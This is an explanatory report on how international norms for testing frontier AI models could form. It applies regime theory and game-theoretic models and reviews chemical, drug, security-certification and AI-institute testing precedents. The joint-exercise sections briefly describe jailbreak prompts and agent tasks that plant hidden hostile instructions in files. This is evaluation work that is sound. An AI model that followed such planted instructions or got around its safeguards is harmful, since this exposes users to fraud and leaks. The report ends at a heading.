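# Conditions for international norms on testing frontier AI models

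## What a testing norm is, and what lets cooperation form and hold

A testing norm for frontier AI models is a shared expectation about who tests the most capable models, how and when they test them, and what follows from the results. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Governments and companies have begun to agree on parts of such a norm, but no international rule yet requires anyone to test a model before releasing it, or requires one country to accept another's results. Political scientists studying tariffs, exchange rates and missiles asked long ago what lets a norm form and what keeps people following it when doing so requires a sacrifice. Most of their vocabulary also applies to AI testing.

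To test a frontier model, evaluators set it tasks under fixed conditions and record what it does. They may ask it for help in making a pathogen, give it tools and a practice computer network to break into, or try to get around the refusals its developer trained into it. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A tester who allows ten attempts and good tools will usually find more than one who allows a single attempt and no tools, so a low score can result from either a weak test or a weak model. Developers run most of these tests on their own models. Others are run by AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models or study how to test them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private firms and non-profit groups also test models, usually with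 whatever access the developer agrees to give them.

### Regimes, and five steps of commitment

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the usual definition of an international regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the expectations of states and other actors converge in a given field. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific orders and prohibitions, and procedures are the established ways of making and carrying out collective choices. In a testing regime, the principle might be that some models are too dangerous to release without testing, and the norm that whoever builds such a model has an obligation to others to test it. A rule would name the tests and the deadline, and a procedure would determine who may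 revise the list of tests.

The layers matter because they change at different speeds. On Krasner's account, a regime survives a change of rules as long as its principles and norms stand. If the parties drop those, they have a new regime or none. A regime weakens when its parts become inconsistent with each other, or when practice no longer follows them. In his example, the protection of diplomats, states that bugged embassies weakened the regime, but because they did it in secret, they left its principles unchallenged. Iran attacked the regime itself when it backed the seizure of American diplomats. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so a testing regime would have to change its rules often, and this would not be a sign of failure. A government that openly declared release more important than testing would be attacking the regime itself.

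Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, doubts that anyone can draw these lines so cleanly. He argues that norms shade into rules, and any judgment that a regime has changed, rather than just its rules, is partly arbitrary. Krasner wants behaviour under a regime to contain some sense of general obligation beyond short-run interest, but Keohane calls a standard of behaviour a norm whatever people's motive for following it. Keohane's usage suits testing better. A developer that tests because its rivals do meets the same expectation as one that tests out of conscience, and an outsider could rarely tell which motive a developer had.

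Commitments on testing can go more or less deep. Five steps, from the shallowest to the deepest, cover most of what anyone has proposed:

1. Shared methods. The parties describe and run their tests in the same way, so that they can compare results. Nobody has to test anything.
2. Common tests. The parties run the same tests, sometimes jointly and on the same model.
3. Mutual acceptance. A test done properly in one country counts in the others.
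4. A duty to test before release.
5. Agreed consequences of a bad result, such as stronger safeguards, a delay or no release at all.

The steps are ordered by how much each requires a party to give up, but parties need not take them in order. A country can impose a domestic duty to test while refusing to recognise any foreign result. Compliance becomes much more burdensome around the third and fourth steps, where the kind of problem the parties face also changes.

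### Two games about testing

Suppose two countries each have an institute that tests models for hacking skill. Country A's institute prefers method X, which gives a model ten attempts at each task, and Country B's prefers method Y, which gives it one attempt with a long time limit. In each cell below, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B uses method X | B uses method Y |
|---|---|---|
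| **A uses method X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses method Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the institutes use different methods, nobody can compare their scores and neither country gains. If they use the same one, both gain and neither has a reason to switch. From the top left cell, A would fall from 3 to 0 by changing its method alone, and B from 2 to 0. This is a coordination problem, in which each party wants to do what the other does. An agreement here is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would respond. The usual examples are agreements on product standards and conventions on radio and air traffic. Keohane adds that parties to a simple coordination game have every reason to tell each other what they want and what they plan to do, so hidden information does little harm.

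Suppose each country has a leading developer. Full testing before release delays that developer and costs it money, but protects everyone from dangerous models. Each government chooses whether to enforce the testing or allow releases without it.

| | B enforces full testing | B waves releases through |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces full testing** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A waves releases through** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

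Whatever B does, A does better by waving releases through, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if B enforces and 1 rather than 0 if B does not. B reasons the same way, so both wave releases through and get 1, although both could have had 3 by enforcing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor questions two suspects in separate rooms and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The four payoffs have standard names: T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for what the party left cooperating alone receives (0). The order T > R > P > S defines the game. Keohane also states the usual extra condition that R exceed the average of T and S, so that an even chance of cheating or being cheated is worse than steady cooperation. These payoffs meet that condition,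 since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5.

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) warns against seeing every situation as a dilemma. If one government would rather have no testing anywhere than testing everywhere, the parties have no common interest, and what looks like failed cooperation is actually conflict. Oye calls this case Deadlock. In the opposite case, Harmony, each side would do the right thing on its own. A developer that wants to learn what its model can do before customers find out will test it even without a norm, so the fact that companies test is weak evidence that a norm exists.

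In a third case, between these two, allowing untested releases while the other side tests brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because an untested model does most of its damage at home. Each government then prefers joint testing to any other outcome, and would skip testing only if it feared the other would too. This is the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who must all keep their posts to catch the deer. Reassurance can solve this problem, whereas a Prisoner's Dilemma needs some kind of penalty. Much of the disagreement about testing norms is about which of these payoff tables matches the situation governments actually face.

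### When repetition makes cooperation pay

A single round of the dilemma ends badly, but states and developers meet many times, and a party that cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later ones. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the party is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose both sides follow a severe policy of enforcing testing until the other side stops, and then never enforcing it again.

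A party that always cooperates receives R in every round, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

If it cheats now, it receives T once and P ever after:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d).

Cooperation pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T(1 − d) + dP, which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so d must be at least 0.5. At d = 0.5, both policies are worth 6. At d = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9. At d = 0.3, cheating is worth about 5.4 and cooperation about 4.3.

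The fraction also shows what would help cooperation. If joint testing became more valuable, raising R to 4, the threshold for d would fall to 0.25. If the prize for releasing first grew until T was 7, the threshold would rise to two thirds. It would also rise to two thirds if mutual neglect of testing were less bad, with P at 2, because the threat to stop cooperating would be a weaker deterrent.

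This assumes that each side notices cheating after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). Slow detection therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, as impatience does. With the same payoffs, d must be at least 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four.

The severe policy makes the algebra simple but would work badly in practice, since a single misread signal would end cooperation for good. Keohane and Oye both draw on the work of Robert Axelrod, who showed that a milder rule, tit for tat, does well in many settings. A player following it cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, which still requires being able to tell what that move was.

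### Four conditions

In this work, cooperation depends on the payoffs, how much the parties value the future, how many parties there are, and what information they have about each other's conduct. Oye treats the first three as his main dimensions and the fourth, which he calls recognition, as necessary for reciprocity to work. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane wrote the closing essay of the collection that Oye's essay opens. According to Oye, they test those dimensions against the collection's case studies and conclude that regimes can reinforce reciprocity by giving it an institutional form.

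The payoffs in these tables can change. Oye notes that publicising an agreement gives governments more to lose by breaking it, as does making investments that would lose their value if it failed. For example, a country that had built its own licensing around a shared test would have to rebuild it after leaving. Governments can also learn things that change what they want. But Krasner argues that regimes have no role where states care only about the gap between themselves and others. If every gain for B counts as an equal loss for A, A and B will never both prefer one cell of a table to another.

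Parties can lengthen the shadow of the future by dividing one large bargain into many small ones. In Oye's example, a deal of thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil gives neither side much temptation to cheat once it is split into a series of payments and deliveries. Frequent model releases divide the testing problem in the same way, since each release gives parties a new chance to comply and to see who has complied. This would stop working if parties believed that a coming release would settle the contest for good. Oye counts a game as repeated only if one round does not transform the payoffs of the next, and in winner-takes-all models of an AI race, one round does transform them.

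Oye gives three reasons why cooperation gets harder as the number of parties grows. First, it takes more effort to find a common interest and agree on it. Second, it becomes more likely that some party is short-sighted, or too weak at home to carry out a policy of reciprocity. Third, the parties can no longer punish only the cheater. If one of twenty parties cheats, the other nineteen cannot withdraw their cooperation without hurting each other. Keohane is more optimistic, because a few large players do most of the bargaining in most negotiations and can watch one another closely.

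However, a smaller group may exclude parties whose cooperation is needed. Two countries can gain by opening their markets to each other even if nobody else joins, but an embargo on a military technology fails if a single supplier breaks it. Testing resembles trade in that any two countries gain from comparable results, and it resembles an embargo in that protection from a dangerous model depends on everyone who can build one. Shallow commitments therefore work in small groups, but deep ones may not.

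Information may matter most. Keohane ranks providing it above everything else regimes do, and explains why with the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so they offer a discounted price for all of them, and owners of sound cars decline to sell. A developer likewise knows far more than any foreign government about its model and about how hard it tried to find the model's dangerous abilities. If governments cannot tell a thorough test from a lazy one, they will trust both less, and the thorough developer will gain nothing from its extra work. Dealers with a reputation to lose solve some of this problem in the car market, and accredited testers could do the same for AI. The parties may also disagree about what counts as cheating. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would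 breach détente. Parties to a testing norm could similarly disagree about whether a developer had complied if it ran every required test but with poor elicitation.

Susan Strange, whom Krasner quotes at length as the dissenter in his collection, argued that regimes give way as soon as bargaining power or perceived interests shift, and that the word "regime" only hides the power underneath. Keohane replies that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Once a regime exists, it supplies information, makes the next agreement easier to reach and makes a single breach affect a government's general reputation, so it can outlast the conditions that produced it. His evidence is mostly economic and comes from the advanced market economies, which had much else in common. Strange's objection has more force in a field where the lead changes hands quickly and governments see a military stake.

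### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a cooperation problem need not be only one of the two games. Almost any agreement can take several forms, and parties rank the forms differently, so they must first bargain over which to adopt and then enforce it. The first table includes a small disagreement of this kind, since A would like everyone to use method X and B would like Y. A duty to test would give them more to disagree about, including whose tests to use, which risks to test for, the model size above which testing is required, and whose inspectors to use.

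Fearon models the bargaining as a contest of endurance in which two states each hold out for the deal they prefer, and bear the losses of having no agreement, until one gives in. They then play a repeated dilemma under the chosen deal. Cooperation in this enforcement phase depends on the same kind of condition as the one above, with d as the discount over the time it takes to detect a breach. Under this condition, lopsided deals are fragile because the state that gains less from cooperation needs a higher d to keep to them. Suppose that a testing agreement favours A's developers, so that mutual cooperation is worth 4 to A and 2 to B while the other payoffs stay the same. A now needs a d of only 0.25, but the agreement lasts only if B's d is at least 0.75.

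The bargaining phase yields the less expected result. Write x and y for what the better and the worse deal are worth to the first state, on a scale from 0 to 1; c₁ and c₂ for what each state loses per year without an agreement; and r for the rate at which both discount the future, so that a small r means a long horizon. If the parties do not settle at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / ( r [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] ).

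If x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and stalemate costs each side 0.2, the delay is 0.4/r, which is four years if r is 10 per cent a year and eight years if it is 5 per cent. A longer horizon makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also makes the terms more worth fighting over, because the winner enjoys them for longer. Higher stalemate costs shorten the delay, so raising them to 0.7 each reduces the four years to two.

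In Fearon's model, states choose between only two deals. He concedes that real negotiators could usually split the difference, so the figures are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is still useful, and so is a corollary he draws. States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it, because they can stall indefinitely or sign at once and ignore what they signed. Hard bargaining over a testing duty would therefore be a mildly encouraging sign, while quick acceptance by every state would be a reason for suspicion.

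### How a norm spreads

Payoff tables start from what the parties already want. Other research examines how an expectation comes to seem normal. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. The first is emergence, when committed advocates persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. After a tipping point comes a cascade, in which other states follow largely because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. The last is internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and that it matters which ones, since some norms cannot achieve their purpose without particular states. For frontier models, which states adopt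 the norm matters more than how many, because sixty countries without a frontier developer could endorse testing before release and change very little.

This account connects to the games through the payoffs, since a government that has come to see untested release as shameful gains less from permitting it. Forming a norm and sustaining it are still different achievements, and neither guarantees that the norm does any good. In their survey of research on regimes, Levy, Young and Zürn describe how researchers first studied how regimes form and later turned to what makes them effective. A testing norm that required only what developers already do would form easily and hold for years without changing what they do.

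People who want a testing norm, or doubt that one is possible, disagree mainly about which condition to work on first. Some would start with shared test methods, the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, because they think coordination is easy and deeper commitments can grow out of it. Others would change the payoffs through side payments, trade measures and small clubs whose benefits outsiders want. Advocates of a standing scientific body argue that governments will not accept burdensome duties until they agree on how large the danger is. Those who put verification first argue that a promise to test is worth little until others can check that it has been kept. A fifth group looks to the developers, who are few, know the tests best and can adopt a common practice without waiting for a treaty. Pessimists expect the rivalry between the United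 States and China to defeat any norm that threatens either country's position.

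## The case for starting with shared test methods

Advocates of shared methods think that testing is mostly a coordination problem. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into a power company's network learns more if it can compare its result with another government's. A developer selling in thirty countries would rather satisfy one set of tests than several. Since nobody gains by dropping a common method, such a norm can start without inspectors or penalties, even among governments that disagree about how dangerous the models are.

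The deeper commitments also depend on shared test methods. A government cannot sensibly accept a foreign result without knowing how the testers got it. A duty to test requires nothing specific until somebody defines the test, and an inspector cannot find a breach of a rule that nobody has written down. If that is right, methods should come first even for people who care mainly about the later steps. Regulators have tried starting with shared methods for chemicals, medicines and computer security, with quite different results.

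### Chemicals: one test for many markets

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, began working on chemical safety in 1971 with a few known hazards such as mercury. Thousands of new chemical products were entering the market every year, and by the mid-1970s the members had concluded that they needed common test methods. In 1981 they adopted Mutual Acceptance of Data, a binding rule that members assessing a chemical's safety must accept data from a laboratory in any other member country if the laboratory followed OECD methods.

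The methods have two parts. Test Guidelines describe how to run particular tests, such as a skin irritation study. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory works, including the layout of testing areas, the calibration of equipment, and the handling of animals and archives. Under a 1989 act, each government runs a programme to monitor its own laboratories. Every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries evaluates that programme on site. A government with good reason to doubt a foreign laboratory can ask that laboratory's government about it, and a company can tell the OECD when a country rejects a study it should have accepted. Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join on the same terms, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have done so.

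Members have to accept each other's data, but each decides for itself how to act on it. One government can ban a pesticide and another can approve it after reading the same study, so members give up little sovereignty by following the rule.

In *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), the OECD puts the net saving from its whole chemicals programme at more than 309 million euros a year. Nearly all of this comes from tests that companies no longer repeat. For pesticides, the OECD's calculation comes down to

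saving = N × C × (m − 1) × q,

where N is the number of new products a year, C is the cost of testing one, m is the number of regional markets it enters, and q is the share of the data that each further market would reject if there were no common rules. With 11 products, 21.5 million euros per product, 3.5 markets and a rejection rate of 35 per cent, the saving is about 207 million euros. The whole programme costs about 8 million.

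The weakest part of this estimate is q, which the OECD based on surveys of companies that benefit from the system. The OECD considers its figure of 35 per cent conservative. If q were 10 per cent, the pesticide saving would fall to about 59 million euros, still several times the cost of the programme. The OECD also leaves out what companies gain by launching sooner, which industry sources put at about as much again. For the developer of a frontier model, whose lead over its rivals may last only months, a delayed launch could easily matter more than the cost of testing.

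The formula also implies a difficulty for AI, since there is nothing to save if only one government requires a test (m = 1). The history of chemicals testing is mildly encouraging here. Members adopted mutual acceptance in 1981, a year before they agreed that governments should have enough information to assess a new chemical before it goes on sale, and most of them set up notification systems only after that agreement. But Japan and the United States had already passed chemical control laws in the 1970s, so companies could expect several regulators to ask for similar tests. AI developers will press for a common standard only to the extent that they expect several governments to require similar tests of their models.

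### Drug trials: harmonising duties that already existed

In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). National laws had already required drug trials for decades, but the three markets had different rules for designing trials and arranging files, so companies were repeating studies. Experts from regulators and companies first agree on a draft of each ICH guideline. The regulators then consult the public at home, and only they can adopt the final text and put it into effect. The guideline on good clinical practice sets out how to run a trial and protect the people in it. Another, the Common Technical Document, gives companies a single structure for their applications.

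A regulator that follows every ICH guideline can still refuse a drug. It can also ask for a limited extra trial, called a "bridging study", when it has reason to think results from another population may not apply to its own. Testing institutes could do the same. For example, a country might accept another's results from hacking tests in English and run its own tests only in its own languages, where a model's safeguards may be weaker.

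China's drug regulator joined the ICH in 2017, 27 years after the ICH was founded, and accepted guidelines that it had mostly not helped to write. So a technical standard can reach a country that its founders left out. But China had a strong commercial reason to join, because drug companies on both sides wanted to sell in each other's markets. The ICH also had duties to harmonise from the start, so its success is weak evidence that shared methods lead to such duties.

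### Why the Common Criteria shrank

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A vendor states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national authority issues a certificate. The certificate carries an evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, which measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A product with a high level may still be insecure in ways the vendor's claims don't cover.

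Under a 2000 arrangement, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL 4, which requires a fairly detailed review of a product's design. Members replaced that arrangement in September 2014. General recognition now stops at EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's information security agency. Recognition above that level requires an evaluation that strictly follows a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements that members have agreed on for one type of product.

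Members retreated because certificates at the same level could stand for very different evaluations. In its *Vision Statement*, the Common Criteria Management Committee asked for "comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results" and wanted recognition to rest on a level that all members could achieve. atsec (2013), a security evaluation firm, blamed members for never specifying what technical competence national authorities and laboratories needed, and for lacking proper procedures to oversee them. The firm had a commercial interest, but the committee's own complaint about comparability points to the same weakness. Protection profiles also took time to write. A year after the committee adopted its plan, none of the 119 profiles that atsec counted on the official list was of the new collaborative kind.

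The Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that all the members supported the profiles when they met in September 2012, but that two objected to the EAL 2 limit. Some European states kept a separate agreement that recognises higher levels among themselves. A text on the Common Criteria Portal, apparently the pre-2014 version, also let a country refuse a certificate for a product that would protect classified information. Membership did not shrink. Administración Electrónica's *Settlement on the recognition of certificates of Common Criteria*, a Spanish government page, lists 26 countries behind the 2014 text, and the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* page reports that Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts certificates without issuing them.

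A laboratory that tests a chemical for skin irritation follows a fixed protocol, and an inspector can check afterwards whether it did. A security evaluation is partly a search for flaws, so a careless search of a bad product can produce the same clean report as a careful search of a good one. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have the same problem, because testers have to search for ways to elicit those abilities. The Common Criteria, which are used for security evaluations, are therefore a closer precedent than chemical testing. If they are a guide, governments could accept each other's results on narrowly specified tests long before they accept each other's assurances that a model is safe.

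### What the Network has done so far

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their new AI safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The first joint exercise took place in the weeks before that meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was then called, published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams used school maths problems and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They chose these tests to study the process of testing, knowing that both were probably too easy to tell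 strong models apart. The American institute also ran a third test in fourteen languages, in which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Prompting on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
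| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gave. Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams swapped code, read the model's answers together, and found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams removed those differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The reading scores stayed apart because the American team had chosen to spend longer improving its instructions to the model, and its score was 9.4 points above the British one. This is about the best evidence there is that shared methods are worth having, because three competent government teams had tested the same model on the same public questions.

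Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, which studied how well safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model out of its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with a slightly different computing setup.

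Human reviewers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The institutes also tested whether a language model could do the grading. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Most often, the grading model had passed a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The Canadian team found that one of the copyright prompts, which concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was a legal request in Canada because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. The same prompt may therefore test different things in different countries.

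The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents, which are models that can plan and use tools to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report two strands of work. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks across nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do harm. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden hostile instructions, or left out information the agent should have asked for.

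Agents did much worse than chatbots had. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40 per cent in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. The two models used as graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages.

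Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models the same baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to these models' results. Making the output more random lowered one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's, so a single fixed setting could have favoured one of them. In 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, the models had run into bugs in the practice computers.

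Network members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped the word "safety" from the group's name. Britain became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The agreed points are quite general, for instance that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that testers should report their uncertainty. The members left open how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities.

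The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The Network wrote it for independent evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It advises them to explore with a handful of questions, adjust their prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, since tuning and scoring on the same questions can inflate the result. Evaluators should always score every model in the same way, but may prompt models differently when they want to see the best that each can do. The reading scores of 2024 had depended on this choice about prompting.

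The list of exclusions covers most of what a government would want to know before the release of a dangerous model. The Network leaves out:

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- expert assessment of specialised skills
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search
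- open-world evaluations, a newer approach
- how to build new tests, and how to interpret results

The last of these omissions may matter most for a norm, because two institutes could follow the guidance exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether it is alarming, even if the test was a good one. The Network does note that many of its practices also suit agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the priority for further guidance. Twenty months after its founding, the Network had produced shared methods for one family of tests and published three joint exercises, in which members treated the results as secondary to the methods.

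### Who chooses the method

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, accepts that states often want a common standard, but argues that they fight over which one and that power decides the outcome. His cases come from broadcasting, satellite imaging, telecommunications and the sharing of radio frequencies. States whose radio signals could interfere with each other set up joint rules, and the terms changed as weaker states gained leverage. States set up no such rules where one side could do as it liked, as the United States could in photographing other countries from space. A strong state can influence who takes part, change the others' payoffs with threats or offers, or move first and leave the rest to adapt. In the earlier example of two countries choosing a test method, if A commits publicly to method X, B does best to follow and receive a payoff of 2, although it would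 have received 3 if both had used method Y.

Much of the Network's record fits this account. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the February consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts, and the July guidance builds on an American draft. The two testing platforms the Network names as examples, Inspect and Moonshot, come from Britain and Singapore. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded every member's role in the three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Automatic grading in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues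 caution that the documents cannot show whether members chose their roles or had to accept them.

None of this prevented agreement, because a country that loses the argument over methods would still rather use the winner's method than have no shared method, and adopting another institute's free software is a small concession. If test results began to determine whether a company could sell its model, the stakes would be higher and, by Fearon's reasoning, the bargaining would take longer.

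Krasner's point about who takes part is harder to answer. NIST says CAISI participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and China is unlikely to adopt methods promoted for that purpose. If two groups of countries base their regulations on different tests, both will find it expensive to switch later. The United States, the leading power, has influenced the guidance more than it has joined in the testing. It is not among the nine participants that Vij and colleagues list for the second exercise, and it did not take part in the third.

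### Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), grant that states keep most of their agreements, but argue that they do so because most agreements require little of them. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs almost no enforcement because states gain little by breaking it. Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating, so they need larger penalties. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements is therefore no evidence that states would comply with deeper ones.

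In the repeated dilemma, shared methods keep the temptation T below the reward R, so the parties do better by cooperating no matter how little they care about the future. A duty to hold back a release for testing could push T well above R, and experience with shared methods would be no evidence of how the parties would behave then. The July guidance is very shallow by this measure, because it is voluntary and largely describes what careful institutes already do.

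Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had set out the opposing view in *On Compliance* (1993), one of the works that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were answering. They argue that governments mostly mean to keep the agreements they sign, because governments negotiated the terms to suit their interests, lack the resources to recalculate every decision, and feel some obligation to keep their word. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take, so they expect clearer rules, open reporting and technical help to do more good than sanctions. In response to the charge that agreements are shallow, they argue that many start that way on purpose. States sign a general framework, learn from working together, and tighten the terms later.

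The 2024 pilot went as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Singapore's low maths score came from settings the teams had not aligned beforehand, and sharing code was enough to correct it. But the three teams were testing a free model on school maths, and none had anything to hide. A developer whose release depended on the score might refuse to hand over its code and records, and outsiders could not then tell an honest mistake from a deliberately weak test.

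The older regimes show that shallow agreements can deepen, though they do not always. OECD members moved from exchanging information to a binding duty to accept data, then agreed on a minimum set of data for new chemicals, and later assessed about 1,200 chemicals already in heavy use. Along the way they added supervision of laboratories, which Downs and his colleagues would consider necessary. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement began with broad recognition and, if atsec is right, poor oversight of laboratories, and later narrowed what they recognised. The Network's guidance covers how independent evaluators can run a good test, but includes no procedure for one country to inspect another's evaluators.

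## The case for side payments, trade measures and small clubs

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that deep agreements need penalties, but a penalty for members who cheat doesn't affect countries that never join. Although governments are supposed to keep the treaties they sign, no rule obliges them to sign. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this freedom not to join is the real limit on cooperation, and that a burdensome norm holds only if its terms leave no country better off outside. Supporters of side payments, trade measures and clubs want to write such terms for AI testing. A club here is a group whose members share a benefit they can withhold from outsiders.

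### Why the fifth country stays out

Suppose ten countries could each require full testing of frontier models. A country that does so loses 10, through spending and delayed releases, and every country, including that one, gains 3 in safety. If z countries require it, each of them gets 3z − 10 and each of the others gets 3z.

| Countries complying | Each complier gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
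|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

A country that complied alone would give up 10 to gain 3, so none does. Countries that sign a treaty decide together. Three members would each lose 1 by complying, so they would not comply, but four would each gain 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop complying and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0, so it stays. A fifth country would not join, because it already gains 12 as an outsider and would gain only 5 as a member. The treaty therefore stops at four members, the smallest whole number above c/b (here 10/3), where c is what a country gives up by complying and b is what each country gains from one country's compliance. Each outsider gains six times as much as a member, and the ten countries together gain only 80 of a possible 200.

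Patience does not help, although the two-player game suggested it would. In the repeated version of Barrett's model, a country that has cheated must make amends by complying for a round while the others do not. With four countries, the three punishers prefer to punish because each gets 3 in that round, compared with 2 if they forgave the cheat and returned to full compliance. With five countries, the punishers would each get 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving, so they would forgive. Because countries would expect this, the threat of punishment would not deter cheating.

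In this model, countries also cooperate most when they have least to gain from it. If complying cost 28, all ten countries would join, but each would gain only 2. If models became more dangerous and b rose to 6, with the cost back at 10, the treaty would shrink to two members and produce a total net gain of 100 out of a possible 500.

The countries in the model are identical, which makes the problem look harder than it is. A treaty among four countries might achieve most of the benefit if those four hosted the leading developers, but it would still give the next country to acquire a leading developer a good reason to stay out.

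### What a penalty or a payment has to be worth

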